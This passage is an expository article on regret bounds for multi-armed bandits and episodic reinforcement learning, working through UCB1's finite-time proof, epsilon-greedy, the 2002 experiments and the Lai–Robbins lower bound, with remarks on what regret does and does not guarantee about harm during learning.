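# Regret bounds for bandits and episodic reinforcement learning, and what they say about safety during learning

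## What regret measures, and the two learning problems

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee about an algorithm that learns by trial and error. It limits how much less reward the algorithm earns while learning than the best fixed behaviour would have earned over the same period. Most of the theory concerns two problems. In a bandit problem, the algorithm repeatedly chooses from the same list of options. In episodic reinforcement learning, each choice also changes the situation in which the algorithm makes the next one. Losses during learning can fall on real customers or patients, so a cap on them is appealing as a safety guarantee, but how much safety it provides depends on which losses the total includes.

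*Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, introduces the subject with a shop that must decide whether to put its "buy it now" button at the top or the bottom of the page. Suppose that 50% of visitors buy when the button is at the top and 60% when it is at the bottom, but the shop does not know this. An obvious procedure is to show each version once and then always show the one with the better average so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the first visitor to the top version buys and the first visitor to the bottom version does not. The bottom version then has an average of zero, while the top version's one sale keeps its average above zero, so the shop shows the worse page forever. More visitors do not help, because only data from the bottom version could correct the mistake, and nobody sees that version any more.

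That bad luck loses the shop about 100 sales per 1,000 visitors when it happens. Averaged over all the possible outcomes of the first two visits, the loss is about 20 sales per 1,000 visitors, or 200 per 10,000. To recover from such bad luck, a learner must sometimes show the page that looks worse.

The same dilemma arose earlier in medicine. William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 because he thought it cruel to keep assigning patients blindly in a trial when one drug appeared to be working better. Large technology companies use bandit algorithms to place adverts and recommend news, but Lattimore and Szepesvári could not name a clinical trial that had used one.

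### The bandit problem

A stochastic bandit has $A$ options, called arms. Each arm $a$ gives a random reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution whose mean $\mu_a$ the learner does not know. The learner picks one arm at each of $n$ plays and sees only that arm's reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists this restricted feedback among the model's essential assumptions, along with bounded rewards and independent draws from an unchanging distribution. The learner also does not need to plan ahead, because its choices do not affect the rewards the arms will give later.

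Write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm. The gap of arm $a$ is $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$, the average loss from playing that arm once. If $X_t$ is the reward at play $t$ and $N_a(n)$ is the number of times the learner plays arm $a$, the regret after $n$ plays is

$$R_n \;=\; n\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n} X_t\Big] \;=\; \sum_{a} \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(n)].$$

The first expression defines regret as what the best arm would earn on average minus what the learner earns on average. The second follows from grouping the plays by arm, since each play of arm $a$ loses $\Delta_a$ on average. In the shop, the top version has a gap of 0.1, so a learner that shows it to 150 of 1,000 visitors has a regret of 15 sales. Nearly every proof about stochastic bandits starts from the second form, which reduces bounding regret to counting how often the learner plays each inferior arm.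 To keep regret low, a learner must limit these plays, more strictly for arms with larger gaps.

A learner that starts out ignorant can't avoid some regret, so what matters is how fast regret grows. The shop's naive procedure has regret proportional to $n$, so its average loss per visitor never goes away. If regret grows more slowly than $n$, the average regret per play, $R_n/n$, tends to zero. Regret of $\sqrt{n}$, for instance, is 10 after 100 plays, or 0.1 per play, and 1,000 after a million plays, or 0.001 per play. The share of plays that go to inferior arms must also tend to zero, because each of those plays adds at least the smallest nonzero gap to the regret. Total regret can still grow without limit, and the learner can still make an occasional bad choice very late. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed $n$, so a bound larger than $n$ adds no information.

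### Episodic decision problems

In many tasks, unlike in a bandit, the learner's choices affect the situations it faces later. The standard model for such tasks is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the learner is in one of $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions. The state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In an episodic MDP, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and then a new one starts afresh. Guarantees for episodic learning depend heavily on this restart, which prevents a mistake in one episode from affecting the next.

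A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every state at every step. Its value function $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the reward that the policy will collect on average from step $h$ to the end of the episode, starting in state $s$. The best achievable value is $V_h^*(s)$. When the transition probabilities are known, one can compute it backwards from the last step:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^*(s') \Big\}, \qquad V_{H+1}^* = 0.$$

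Here $r_h(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version in which the learner knows the reward function from the start but must learn the transition probabilities.

An invented example has three states: ill, well and worse. Each episode is a new patient, who arrives ill and makes two visits. At the first visit, the doctor chooses between two drugs. The standard drug is easy to tolerate, so it gives an immediate reward of 0.5, and it leaves the patient well with probability 0.2 and still ill with probability 0.8. The strong drug has side effects, so its immediate reward is only 0.3, but it leaves the patient well with probability 0.9 and worse with probability 0.1. The second visit gives a reward of 1 if the patient is well, 0.5 if still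 ill and 0 if worse, whatever the doctor does then.

Working backwards, we find that the standard drug is worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1 and the strong drug is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2. The best policy therefore gives the strong drug, and $V_1^*(\text{ill}) = 1.2$. A learner that looked only at the immediate reward would choose the standard drug.

Regret over $K$ episodes adds up the shortfall in value:

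$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k) \Big),$$

where $s_1^k$ is the first state of episode $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the policy that the learner follows in it. A doctor who gives the standard drug to 200 of the first 1,000 patients and the strong drug to the rest has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. The total number of steps is $T = HK$, and with rewards between 0 and 1 that is also the most that regret can be.

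Episodic algorithms estimate what each action does in each state and reuse the estimates across policies. This lets them avoid treating every policy as a separate bandit arm, which would take $A^{SH}$ arms even counting only the policies that choose a definite action each time. That is 64 arms in the example, and about $10^{30}$ with two actions, ten states and ten steps. Low regret also yields a usable policy at the end. If every episode starts in the same state, a policy drawn at random from the $K$ that the learner used falls short of the best, on average, by the expected regret divided by $K$.

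### Kinds of guarantee

Two regret bounds with the same formula can guarantee very different things. The bandit regret defined above is an average over all possible runs. Adding up the gaps of the arms the learner actually played gives the regret of a single run instead. The episodic sum is also for a single run, because the policies depend on the data. A bound on expected regret limits the average of these single-run values, whereas a high-probability bound limits the value in each run except for a fraction $\delta$ of runs.

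An algorithm that loses 10 in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the remaining 1% has an expected regret of 19.9. Its regret is at most 10 with probability 99%, but that would still be true if the bad runs lost a million. Someone who will run the algorithm only once, on something that matters, would want to know both how bad the bad runs are and how often they happen. A bound on expected regret can be converted into a high-probability bound, but the result is loose. From an expected regret of 20, Markov's inequality guarantees only that regret stays below 2,000 with probability at least 99%.

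Regret bounds also differ in which problems they cover. An instance-dependent bound depends on features of the particular problem, usually the gaps. A typical one grows with $1/\Delta$, because a small difference takes long to detect. It is therefore a hundred times larger for a gap of 0.001 than for a gap of 0.1. Yet with a gap of 0.001, a learner can lose at most one unit of reward in 1,000 plays, even if every choice is wrong. This limit makes it possible to prove a worst-case bound, which holds for all gaps at once and grows roughly like $\sqrt{n}$ for good bandit algorithms. The worst-case bound is the one to use before learning begins, when nobody knows the gaps. It is often written as $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n})$, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

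Those hidden terms matter most when a result is asymptotic, meaning that it describes only the limit as $n$ goes to infinity. An algorithm could choose the wrong arm for its first million plays and still satisfy an excellent asymptotic bound. A finite-time bound holds at every $n$, with all its terms written out. According to Chen and colleagues, early theory for the core algorithms of reinforcement learning was mostly asymptotic, with the numbers of states, actions and steps fixed as the amount of data grew. It therefore offers little help with large problems, where those numbers can be much larger than the amount of data available.

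### Confidence intervals and optimism

To decide when an arm has had enough plays, a learner needs to know how far an observed average can lie from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality answers this for any rewards between 0 and 1. If $\hat\mu$ is the average of $m$ independent rewards with true mean $\mu$, then

$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2},$$

and so, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2m)}$, where log is the natural logarithm.

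Suppose 55 of 100 visitors buy from the top version. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is 0.136, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.69, which is far too wide to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6. Shrinking the margin to 0.05, half the gap between those two rates, takes 738 visitors. The margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a gap half as large needs four times the data.

This interval is valid for one arm after a number of plays fixed in advance. A learner uses many intervals, and how often it has played each arm depends on earlier random outcomes. Proofs handle this by using a much higher confidence level for each interval, which widens it only modestly because $\delta$ is inside a logarithm. Making $\delta$ a million times smaller widens the margin in the example from 0.136 to 0.296. Many of the logarithms in regret bounds come from this adjustment.

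A learner can also use the intervals to choose between options. An optimistic learner acts as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow, and takes the one that looks best. If the option is that good, the learner gets a high reward, and if it isn't, the lower-than-expected rewards bring the estimate down.

Suppose only 20 visitors have seen the bottom version of the page, and 9 of them bought. Its average of 0.45 is lower than the top version's 0.55, but its margin is 0.304, so its plausible best is 0.754, compared with 0.686 for the top version. The optimistic learner therefore shows the bottom version, and the shop avoids the trap it fell into earlier. The margin added to each average is called the bonus, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) state the principle more generally in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit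 Problems*. The learner considers all the environments consistent with the data and picks the most favourable. This general form applies to MDPs as well as bandits.

Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that optimism can fail outright when an action yields no information about its own quality. It can also explore inefficiently when a low-reward action would reveal a great deal about the others, since an optimistic learner has no reason to take that action.

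### Reward and harm

Regret is calculated from reward alone, with no separate term for harm. In the medical example, a doctor who gives the strong drug to all 1,000 patients has zero regret, although about 100 of them get worse. A doctor who gives everyone the standard drug makes nobody worse but has a regret of 100.

The designer of the reward function can lower the reward for patients who get worse, and a large enough penalty makes the standard drug the better choice. But enough benefit to other patients can still outweigh that penalty, so a firm limit on harm has to be set separately from the reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, a constrained MDP, which maximises one value function while requiring others to stay above set levels. An ordinary regret bound doesn't show whether a learner meets those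 requirements, during learning or afterwards.

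## UCB1: a bandit bound that holds after any number of plays

An optimistic learner adds a bonus to each arm's average, but the principle of optimism does not specify how large the bonus should be. The learner can get stuck on the worse page, as the shop did, if the bonus is too small, and it keeps returning to arms it has good reason to reject if the bonus is too large. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) gave a one-line formula for the bonus and proved an upper bound on regret that holds after any number of plays. They called the algorithm UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound.

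### From the limit to every n

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that the regret of any algorithm that learns well on every problem must eventually grow at least in proportion to $\ln n$, the natural logarithm of the number of plays. They also found rules that achieve this growth for families of reward distributions with a single parameter. These rules compute an index for each arm and play the arm with the highest index. The index is generally hard to compute because it depends on the whole sequence of rewards from the arm. In 1995, Agrawal simplified it to a function of the arm's total reward. Regret still grows logarithmically with the simpler index, though sometimes with a larger constant.

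These results are asymptotic. They bound the expected number of plays of an inferior arm by $(C + o(1)) \ln n$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the arms and $o(1)$ is a term that tends to zero at an unspecified speed. Auer and colleagues removed the unspecified term, but their constant in front of $\ln n$ is larger. Their bound covers rewards with any distribution between 0 and 1, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the distributions or how long it will run. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves finite-time guarantees for an older rule, an index that Lai proposed in the 1980s.

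### The index

UCB1 starts by playing each arm once. After $t$ plays in total, it computes for every arm

$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward so far and $N_a$ is the number of times the learner has played it. It then plays the arm with the highest index.

The bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in a given direction to $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\ln t/m}$ gives $e^{-4\ln t} = t^{-4}$, so the confidence level rises as the run goes on. In the shop, where 55 of 100 visitors bought from the top version and 9 of 20 from the bottom one, $t$ is 120 and the allowed error probability is about one in 200 million. The bonuses are 0.309 and 0.692, more than twice the 95% margins. The indices are 0.859 and 1.142, so UCB1 shows the bottom version next.

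Each play of an arm shrinks its bonus, while the bonus of an arm that is not being played slowly grows with $\ln t$. That growth gets the shop out of its trap. Suppose the first visitor to the top version buys and the first visitor to the bottom version does not. Even if every later visitor to the top version buys, after six visits its index is 1 + 0.847 = 1.847 and the index of the bottom version is 0 + 1.893. UCB1 therefore shows the bottom version again by the seventh visitor at the latest. For the same reason, UCB1 never abandons an arm for good, though it returns to bad arms at longer and longer intervals.

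### The proof

Theorem 1 of Auer and colleagues states that for any $A \ge 2$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and after any number $n$ of plays,

$$R_n \;\le\; 8\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0} \frac{\ln n}{\Delta_a} \;+\; \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_a \Delta_a .$$

Since regret is the sum of each gap times the expected number of plays of that arm, it is enough to bound the plays of one inferior arm $a$ with gap $\Delta$. Suppose that after $t$ plays the learner has played the best arm $s$ times and arm $a$ $m$ times, and write $c_s$ and $c_m$ for their bonuses. UCB1 can choose arm $a$ only if its index is at least as high as that of the best arm. In that case at least one of three things must be true:

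- the best arm looks much worse than it is: $\hat\mu^* \le \mu^* - c_s$;
- arm $a$ looks much better than it is: $\hat\mu_a \ge \mu_a + c_m$;
- arm $a$ has had too few plays to tell the two apart: $\Delta < 2c_m$.

To see why, suppose that all three are false. Then

$$\hat\mu^* + c_s \;>\; \mu^* \;=\; \mu_a + \Delta \;\ge\; \mu_a + 2c_m \;>\; \hat\mu_a + c_m .$$

The best arm has the higher index, so UCB1 does not choose arm $a$.

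Arm $a$ has had too few plays when $\Delta < 2\sqrt{2\ln t/m}$, or equivalently $m < 8\ln t/\Delta^2$. Because $t$ never exceeds $n$, this can't happen once the arm has had $8\ln n/\Delta^2$ plays, rounded up to a whole number. After that, UCB1 plays the arm only when one of the two averages is badly wrong.

For fixed $s$ and $m$, Hoeffding's inequality gives each of these errors a probability of at most $t^{-4}$. However, $s$ and $m$ are not fixed, because they depend on the very rewards being averaged. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, calls this the delicate point of the proof. The remedy is to allow for every possible pair of counts. There are fewer than $t^2$ pairs, and each contributes at most $2t^{-4}$, so the chance of a serious error after $t$ plays is at most $2t^{-2}$. Summed over all $t$, this comes to at most $2 \times \pi^2/6 =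 \pi^2/3$, or about 3.3 plays over an unlimited run. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)] \;\le\; \frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3},$$

where the 1 covers the rounding. Multiplying by $\Delta$ and adding up the inferior arms gives the theorem.

Halving an arm's gap doubles its leading term in the bound, because ruling out the arm takes four times as many plays and each play adds half as much regret.

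The proof holds under weaker assumptions than those of the bandit model. Rewards from different arms may depend on one another, and so may successive rewards from the same arm, provided that the expected reward given the arm's past is always $\mu_a$. If that expected reward changes, the bound can fail. Seldin sets students the exercise of constructing a sequence of rewards on which UCB1's regret grows in proportion to the number of plays. The proof also requires rewards to have a known range. For normally distributed rewards with unknown variance, Auer and colleagues offered a separate algorithm, whose proof relies on two inequalities that they could check only numerically. The proof for bounded rewards doesn't depend on such inequalities, and versions of the UCB bound have been checked by computer. Degenne and Rauber formalised one in the proof checker Lean, in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*,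 and Faber (2025) formalised one in Isabelle, in *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*.

### Two arms paying 0.9 and 0.8

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. After 100,000 plays, the bound is $8 \times 11.51/0.1 + 4.29 \times 0.1$, or about 921. A learner that chose the worse arm every time would have a regret of 10,000. If the arms were treatments and the rewards were recoveries, the theorem would guarantee that, on average, at most about 921 of 100,000 patients had avoidable failures and at most about 9,215 received the worse treatment.

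Early in the run, the bound is too loose to be useful. After 1,000 plays it is 553, but no learner's regret can exceed 100 by then. The bound first falls below the trivial one, $0.1n$, at about 7,100 plays. After that it quickly shrinks relative to the trivial bound, because each doubling of $n$ adds only 55 to it. At a million plays it is about 1,106, while the worst possible regret is 100,000.

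Much of the 921 comes from looseness in the proof. Auer and colleagues summed over every pair of counts, although each of the two errors involves only one count. Seldin calls this "one unnecessary union bound", where a union bound adds up the probabilities of several errors. Treating each error separately leaves a sum over $t$ counts instead of $t^2$ pairs, so an error probability of $t^{-3}$ per interval is enough. The bonus can then shrink to $\sqrt{3\ln t/(2N_a)}$, which reduces the constant 8 to 6 and the bound in the example to 691. Seldin also shows how to reach 4 with a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln t/N_a}$, but the expected number of serious errors then grows with $\ln n$ instead of staying below a constant. This changes the second term of the bound to $(2\ln n+3)\sum_a\Delta_a$, and the bound for the two arms becomes 463.

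An upper bound doesn't show how much regret to expect. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, found a formula that does. They reasoned that UCB1 always plays the arm with the highest index and thereby lowers it, so the indices of all the arms should stay roughly level. Ignoring random noise, the final numbers of plays then satisfy

$$\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{N_a}} \;=\; \text{the same value for every arm}, \qquad \sum_a N_a = n .$$

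They proved that the true counts come close to the solution of the equations when rewards are normally distributed and the bonus uses the final $\ln n$ throughout. In their simulations with two arms and 3,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 runs, predicted and actual regret were nearly equal. For arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 and 100,000 plays, the equations give about 1,730 plays of the worse arm and a regret of about 173. These figures are only estimates because the rewards are not normal, but they suggest that the 2002 bound is about five times too high in this case.

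### A bound without the gaps

To turn Theorem 1 into a worst-case bound, one has to deal with very small gaps, for which it exceeds the most that the learner can lose. The figures for two arms and 100,000 plays show where this happens:

| Gap | Most that 100,000 plays can lose | Bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30,000 | 308 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 921 |
| 0.03 | 3,000 | 3,070 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,210 |
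| 0.001 | 100 | 92,103 |

Regret cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers in a row. That smaller number peaks at roughly 3,035, where the columns cross at a gap of about 0.03. This worst-case gap shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ as the number of plays $n$ grows.

With many arms, some gaps may be large and others small. Chen and colleagues handle this by splitting the arms at a threshold. They work with normally distributed rewards and a number of plays known in advance, but the same steps apply to UCB1. Choose a threshold $D$. All the arms with gaps below $D$ together lose at most $nD$, because no play of any of them costs more than $D$. Each arm with a gap of at least $D$ loses at most $8\ln n/D$ plus a constant below 4.3. Therefore

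$$R_n \;\le\; nD + \frac{8A\ln n}{D} + 4.3A .$$

A higher threshold raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when $D = \sqrt{8A\ln n/n}$, and then

$$R_n \;\le\; 4\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{A\,n\ln n} + 4.3A .$$

UCB1 does not use $D$, which appears only in the proof, so a single run satisfies both this worst-case bound and the instance-dependent one. For two arms and 100,000 plays, the worst-case formula gives about 8,600. The crossing point in the table gives a tighter bound, because the general derivation adds the regret from small and large gaps together and counts the best arm as an inferior one. After about 400 plays, the formula drops below $n$, the largest possible regret if the gaps might be as large as 1.

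The $\ln n$ under the root reflects how UCB1 can actually perform, not just the crudeness of the splitting argument. Han and colleagues showed that for some choice of gaps UCB1's regret does grow like $\sqrt{A\,n\ln n}$, again for normally distributed rewards and a bonus based on the final $\ln n$. Removing the logarithm requires a different algorithm, such as MOSS, which changes the bonus.

### Simpler rules and what they need to know

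A simpler rule than UCB1 is to play the arms equally often for a fixed period and then commit to the arm with the best average. This rule can have a much lower regret bound, but calculating the best exploration period requires knowing both the gap between the arms and the length of the run. Seldin does this calculation for two arms when the learner knows the gap but not which arm is better. With a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 plays, the learner should explore for about 2,760 plays. Half of those go to the worse arm, which adds 138 to the regret. The chance of then committing to the wrong arm is at most 0.002, and that mistake would add up to 10,000, so it contributes at most 20 to the expected regret. The total of 158 is far below UCB1's guarantee of 921. With more arms, exploration must last long enough to detect the smallest gap, even if most of the arms are obviously bad.

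Another old rule, ε-greedy, spreads the exploration over the whole run. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it plays the arm with the best average. If $\varepsilon$ is constant, the random plays never become rarer, so regret grows linearly. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the two arms above, one play in twenty is a random play of the worse arm, which adds an average of 0.005 to the regret per play. That comes to 500 after 100,000 plays and 50,000 after ten million, when UCB1's bound is about 1,290.

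The obvious repair is to let the exploration probability fall over time. Auer and colleagues analysed a rule they called εₙ-greedy, with

$$\varepsilon_n = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{cA}{d^2 n}\Big\},$$

where $c$ and $d$ are numbers that the user chooses. They proved that if $c$ is large enough (above 5, say) and $d$ is no larger than the smallest nonzero gap, then the probability of choosing a given inferior arm at play $n$ is at most about $c/(d^2n)$. Adding up $1/n$ over the run gives logarithmic regret. In one respect this is a stronger result than Theorem 1, because it limits the chance of a bad choice at each late play as well as the total.

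The condition on $d$ is there so that random plays supply enough data to keep the averages in the right order. By play $n$, each arm has had roughly $(c/d^2)\ln n$ random plays. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an average is wrong by half the gap is then roughly $n^{-c\Delta^2/(2d^2)}$. With $c = 6$ and $d$ equal to the gap, this is $n^{-3}$, which is negligible next to the exploration itself. With $d$ at twice the gap, it is $n^{-0.75}$, which falls more slowly than $1/n$, so the argument no longer gives logarithmic regret.

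Choosing a very small $d$ to be safe adds a lot of regret. In the example with $c = 6$, the correct value $d = 0.1$ makes the first 1,200 plays entirely random, and random plays over the whole run of 100,000 add about 325 to the regret. With $d = 0.01$, all 100,000 plays would be random, and the regret would be 5,000. UCB1 has no $d$ to choose. Each arm's bonus depends on how many times that arm has been played, so UCB1 soon plays an arm with a large gap only rarely, without anyone having to specify the gap.

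### The 2002 experiments

Auer and colleagues also tested the algorithms on seven problems in which every arm pays either 0 or 1. Three problems had two arms, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.55 and 0.45. Three more used the same pairs of probabilities with ten arms, one at the higher value and nine at the lower. The seventh also had ten arms, with one at 0.9 and three each at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each run lasted 100,000 plays, and the published curves average 100 runs, which is too few to show how the algorithms behave in their worst run out of a thousand.

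The curves do not include plain UCB1. They show a variant called UCB1-Tuned, which replaces the bonus with

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}\,\min\Big\{\frac14,\ V_a\Big\}},$$

where $V_a$ is an optimistic estimate of the variance of the arm's rewards and 1/4 is the largest variance that a reward of 0 or 1 can have. This bonus is never more than about 35% of UCB1's, so an arm needs at most an eighth as many plays to bring it down to a given size. According to the authors, UCB1-Tuned did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over. With the 1/4 in place, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a serious error only to $t^{-1/2}$, where UCB1 has $t^{-4}$, and the sum of those chances over the run grows without limit.

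εₙ-greedy had the lowest regret on most of the problems, but only after help that no real user would have. The experimenters set $d$ to the true gap and searched for the best $c$ on each problem separately. No single value of $c$ worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance fell off quickly away from the best one. Even with this help the rule did less well on the problem with three levels of inferior arm and on the one with nine arms at 0.45. The authors put this down to its exploring all the arms equally, including those it already has reason to think poor. UCB1-Tuned came close to the well-tuned εₙ-greedy in most cases with no tuning at all.

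A third algorithm, UCB2, always did slightly worse in the tests than UCB1-Tuned. UCB2 plays its chosen arm in blocks of growing length, and it has the best proved bound of the three, with a leading constant that can be brought close to a sixteenth of UCB1's. UCB1-Tuned, the version the authors preferred in practice, has no proved bound. Anyone relying on a bound for safety may therefore lose the proof by switching to the algorithm that performs better in tests.

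### One proof for many algorithms

Many later bandit algorithms estimate the averages or the bonus differently, but their regret proofs are much like the one above. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, states the common part as a theorem. Its only requirement for an algorithm's estimates is that, with high probability, every estimate from $m$ plays is within a radius $r(m)$ of the true value, for all $m$ up to $n$, where $r(m)$ shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\ln n/m}$. Once these bounds hold, the rest of the proof is deterministic.

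Krishnamurthy sets the failure probability at $1/(An)$ for each arm, so all the intervals hold at once with probability at least $1 - 1/n$. If any interval fails, the learner plays an inferior arm at most $n$ times, which adds at most one play to the expected number. If they all hold, a first lemma shows that the radius of an inferior arm's interval falls below a quarter of the arm's gap after a number of plays proportional to $\ln n/\Delta^2$. A second lemma is meant to show that the learner cannot play the arm again after that.

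As written, the second lemma does not quite prove this. It shows that another play would require the estimate for the inferior arm or for the best arm to be off by at least a quarter of the gap, and the proof of the theorem then rules out both errors. But the best arm may have had only a few plays, and its estimate can then be off by that much while staying inside its wide interval. Auer and colleagues used a step that fixes this. The upper end of the best arm's interval is at least $\mu^*$ as long as the interval holds, no matter how wide it is. The inferior arm can match that only if $\mu_a + 2r(m) \ge \mu^*$, which means that twice its radius is at least its gap. This cannot happen once the radius is below a quarter of the gap, so the theorem's conclusion still holds, and the expected number of plays of each inferior arm grows at most like $\ln n/\Delta^2$.

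Krishnamurthy applies the theorem to UCB1's index and to UCB-V. Like UCB1-Tuned, UCB-V uses estimated variances, but it adds a term to the bonus that makes a proof possible. The theorem also covers algorithms for a finite list of arms whose average rewards follow a linear formula. It covers rewards with occasional extreme values too, if the learner replaces the plain average with a more robust estimate. In each case, the new step is to prove that the intervals hold. *UCB-min* (2026) reuses the old calculation for a combination of UCB1 and UCB-V. It bounds the plays of an inferior arm by a sum in which every term already appears in the proof for UCB1 or the proof for UCB-V, so the combination's expected regret is at most the sum of their bounds.

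Krishnamurthy's theorem does not apply when an adversary chooses the rewards, and it generally does not apply when the gaps change with information the learner sees before each play. Its bounds all depend on the gaps, so a worst-case guarantee still needs the separate step of splitting the arms.

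## The least regret any bandit algorithm can have

For arms with mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, tighter proofs and smaller bonuses cut UCB1's regret bound after 100,000 plays from 921 to 463. Lower bounds limit how much further any algorithm in some class could reduce regret. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) proved the oldest of these. Its bound grows with the logarithm of the number of plays, multiplied by a constant that depends on how hard it is to tell one arm's rewards from another's.

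### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose each play of an arm is either a success, with reward 1, or a failure, with reward 0, and the learner must determine whether the probability of success is 0.8 or 0.9. A success is 8/9 as likely if the probability is 0.8 as it is if the probability is 0.9, and a failure is twice as likely. Multiplying these factors over all the plays gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour 0.8 over 0.9. Its logarithm falls by 0.118 after each success and rises by 0.693 after each failure. If the true probability is 0.8, the average change per play is 0.8 × (−0.118) + 0.2 × 0.693, or about 0.044.

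That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For rewards of 0 or 1 with success probabilities $p$ (the truth) and $q$ (the alternative), it is

$$\mathrm{kl}(p,q) \;=\; p\,\big(\ln p-\ln q\big) \;+\; (1-p)\,\big(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\big).$$

It is zero only when $p = q$, and it is not symmetric: kl(0.9, 0.8) is about 0.037. After $m$ plays the data typically favour the truth by a factor of about $e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(p,q)}$, so for 0.8 against 0.9 a factor of 1,000 takes about 156 plays. Two standard inequalities relate the divergence to the gap:

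$$2(p-q)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{kl}(p,q) \;\le\; \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The left-hand inequality is Pinsker's. Here it gives 0.02, less than half the true value of 0.044. UCB1 relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the gap, so UCB1 uses less than half of the available evidence.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

No lower bound can cover every learner on every problem. A learner that always plays the first arm has no regret when that arm happens to be the best. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only consistent learners. On every problem in the class, a consistent learner plays each inferior arm fewer than $n^\alpha$ times on average once $n$ is large enough, however small the positive number $\alpha$. UCB1 qualifies, because $\ln n$ grows more slowly than any power of $n$. For rewards of 0 or 1, every consistent learner satisfies

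$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)]}{\ln n} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}, \qquad \liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{R_n}{\ln n} \;\ge\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}.$$

When two arms have mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the worse arm must get at least about $22.5\ln n$ plays asymptotically, while UCB1's guarantee allows up to about $800\ln n$. At $n$ = 100,000, these leading terms are 259 and 9,210 plays, which correspond to regrets of about 26 and 921.

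The proof compares two worlds. In the real one, the arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. In the other, the second arm's average is slightly more than 0.9, which makes it the best. Only plays of the second arm can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose that in the real world the learner usually plays that arm just 130 times out of $n = 100{,}000$. The data are then about $e^{130 \times 0.044}$, or roughly 316, times as likely in the real world as in the other. So in the other world the learner would still play the second arm this rarely with a probability of about 1 in 316. It would then be playing the wrong arm nearly 100,000 times, which adds about 316, or $\sqrt n$, to the average number of wrong plays. For a consistent learner, that number cannot keep growing at this rate as $n$ increases.

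Suppose the learner usually stops after $(1-\varepsilon)\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ plays of the worse arm. In the other world, where that arm is the best, the same data would occur with probability about $n^{-(1-\varepsilon)}$. The expected number of wrong plays there would then be about $n \times n^{-(1-\varepsilon)} = n^{\varepsilon}$, which violates consistency. The learner must therefore play the worse arm nearly $\ln n/\mathrm{kl}$ times to rule out the other world. Converting probabilities from one world to another in this way is called a change of measure. The full proof must also control random variation in the likelihood ratio.

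Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, found a way to avoid that last complication. Since the worlds differ only in arm $a$, the divergence between their complete records of play is $\mathbb{E}[N_a(n)]$ times the divergence for one play. Summarising data can never increase the divergence, so reducing each record to the fraction of plays that went to arm $a$ leaves

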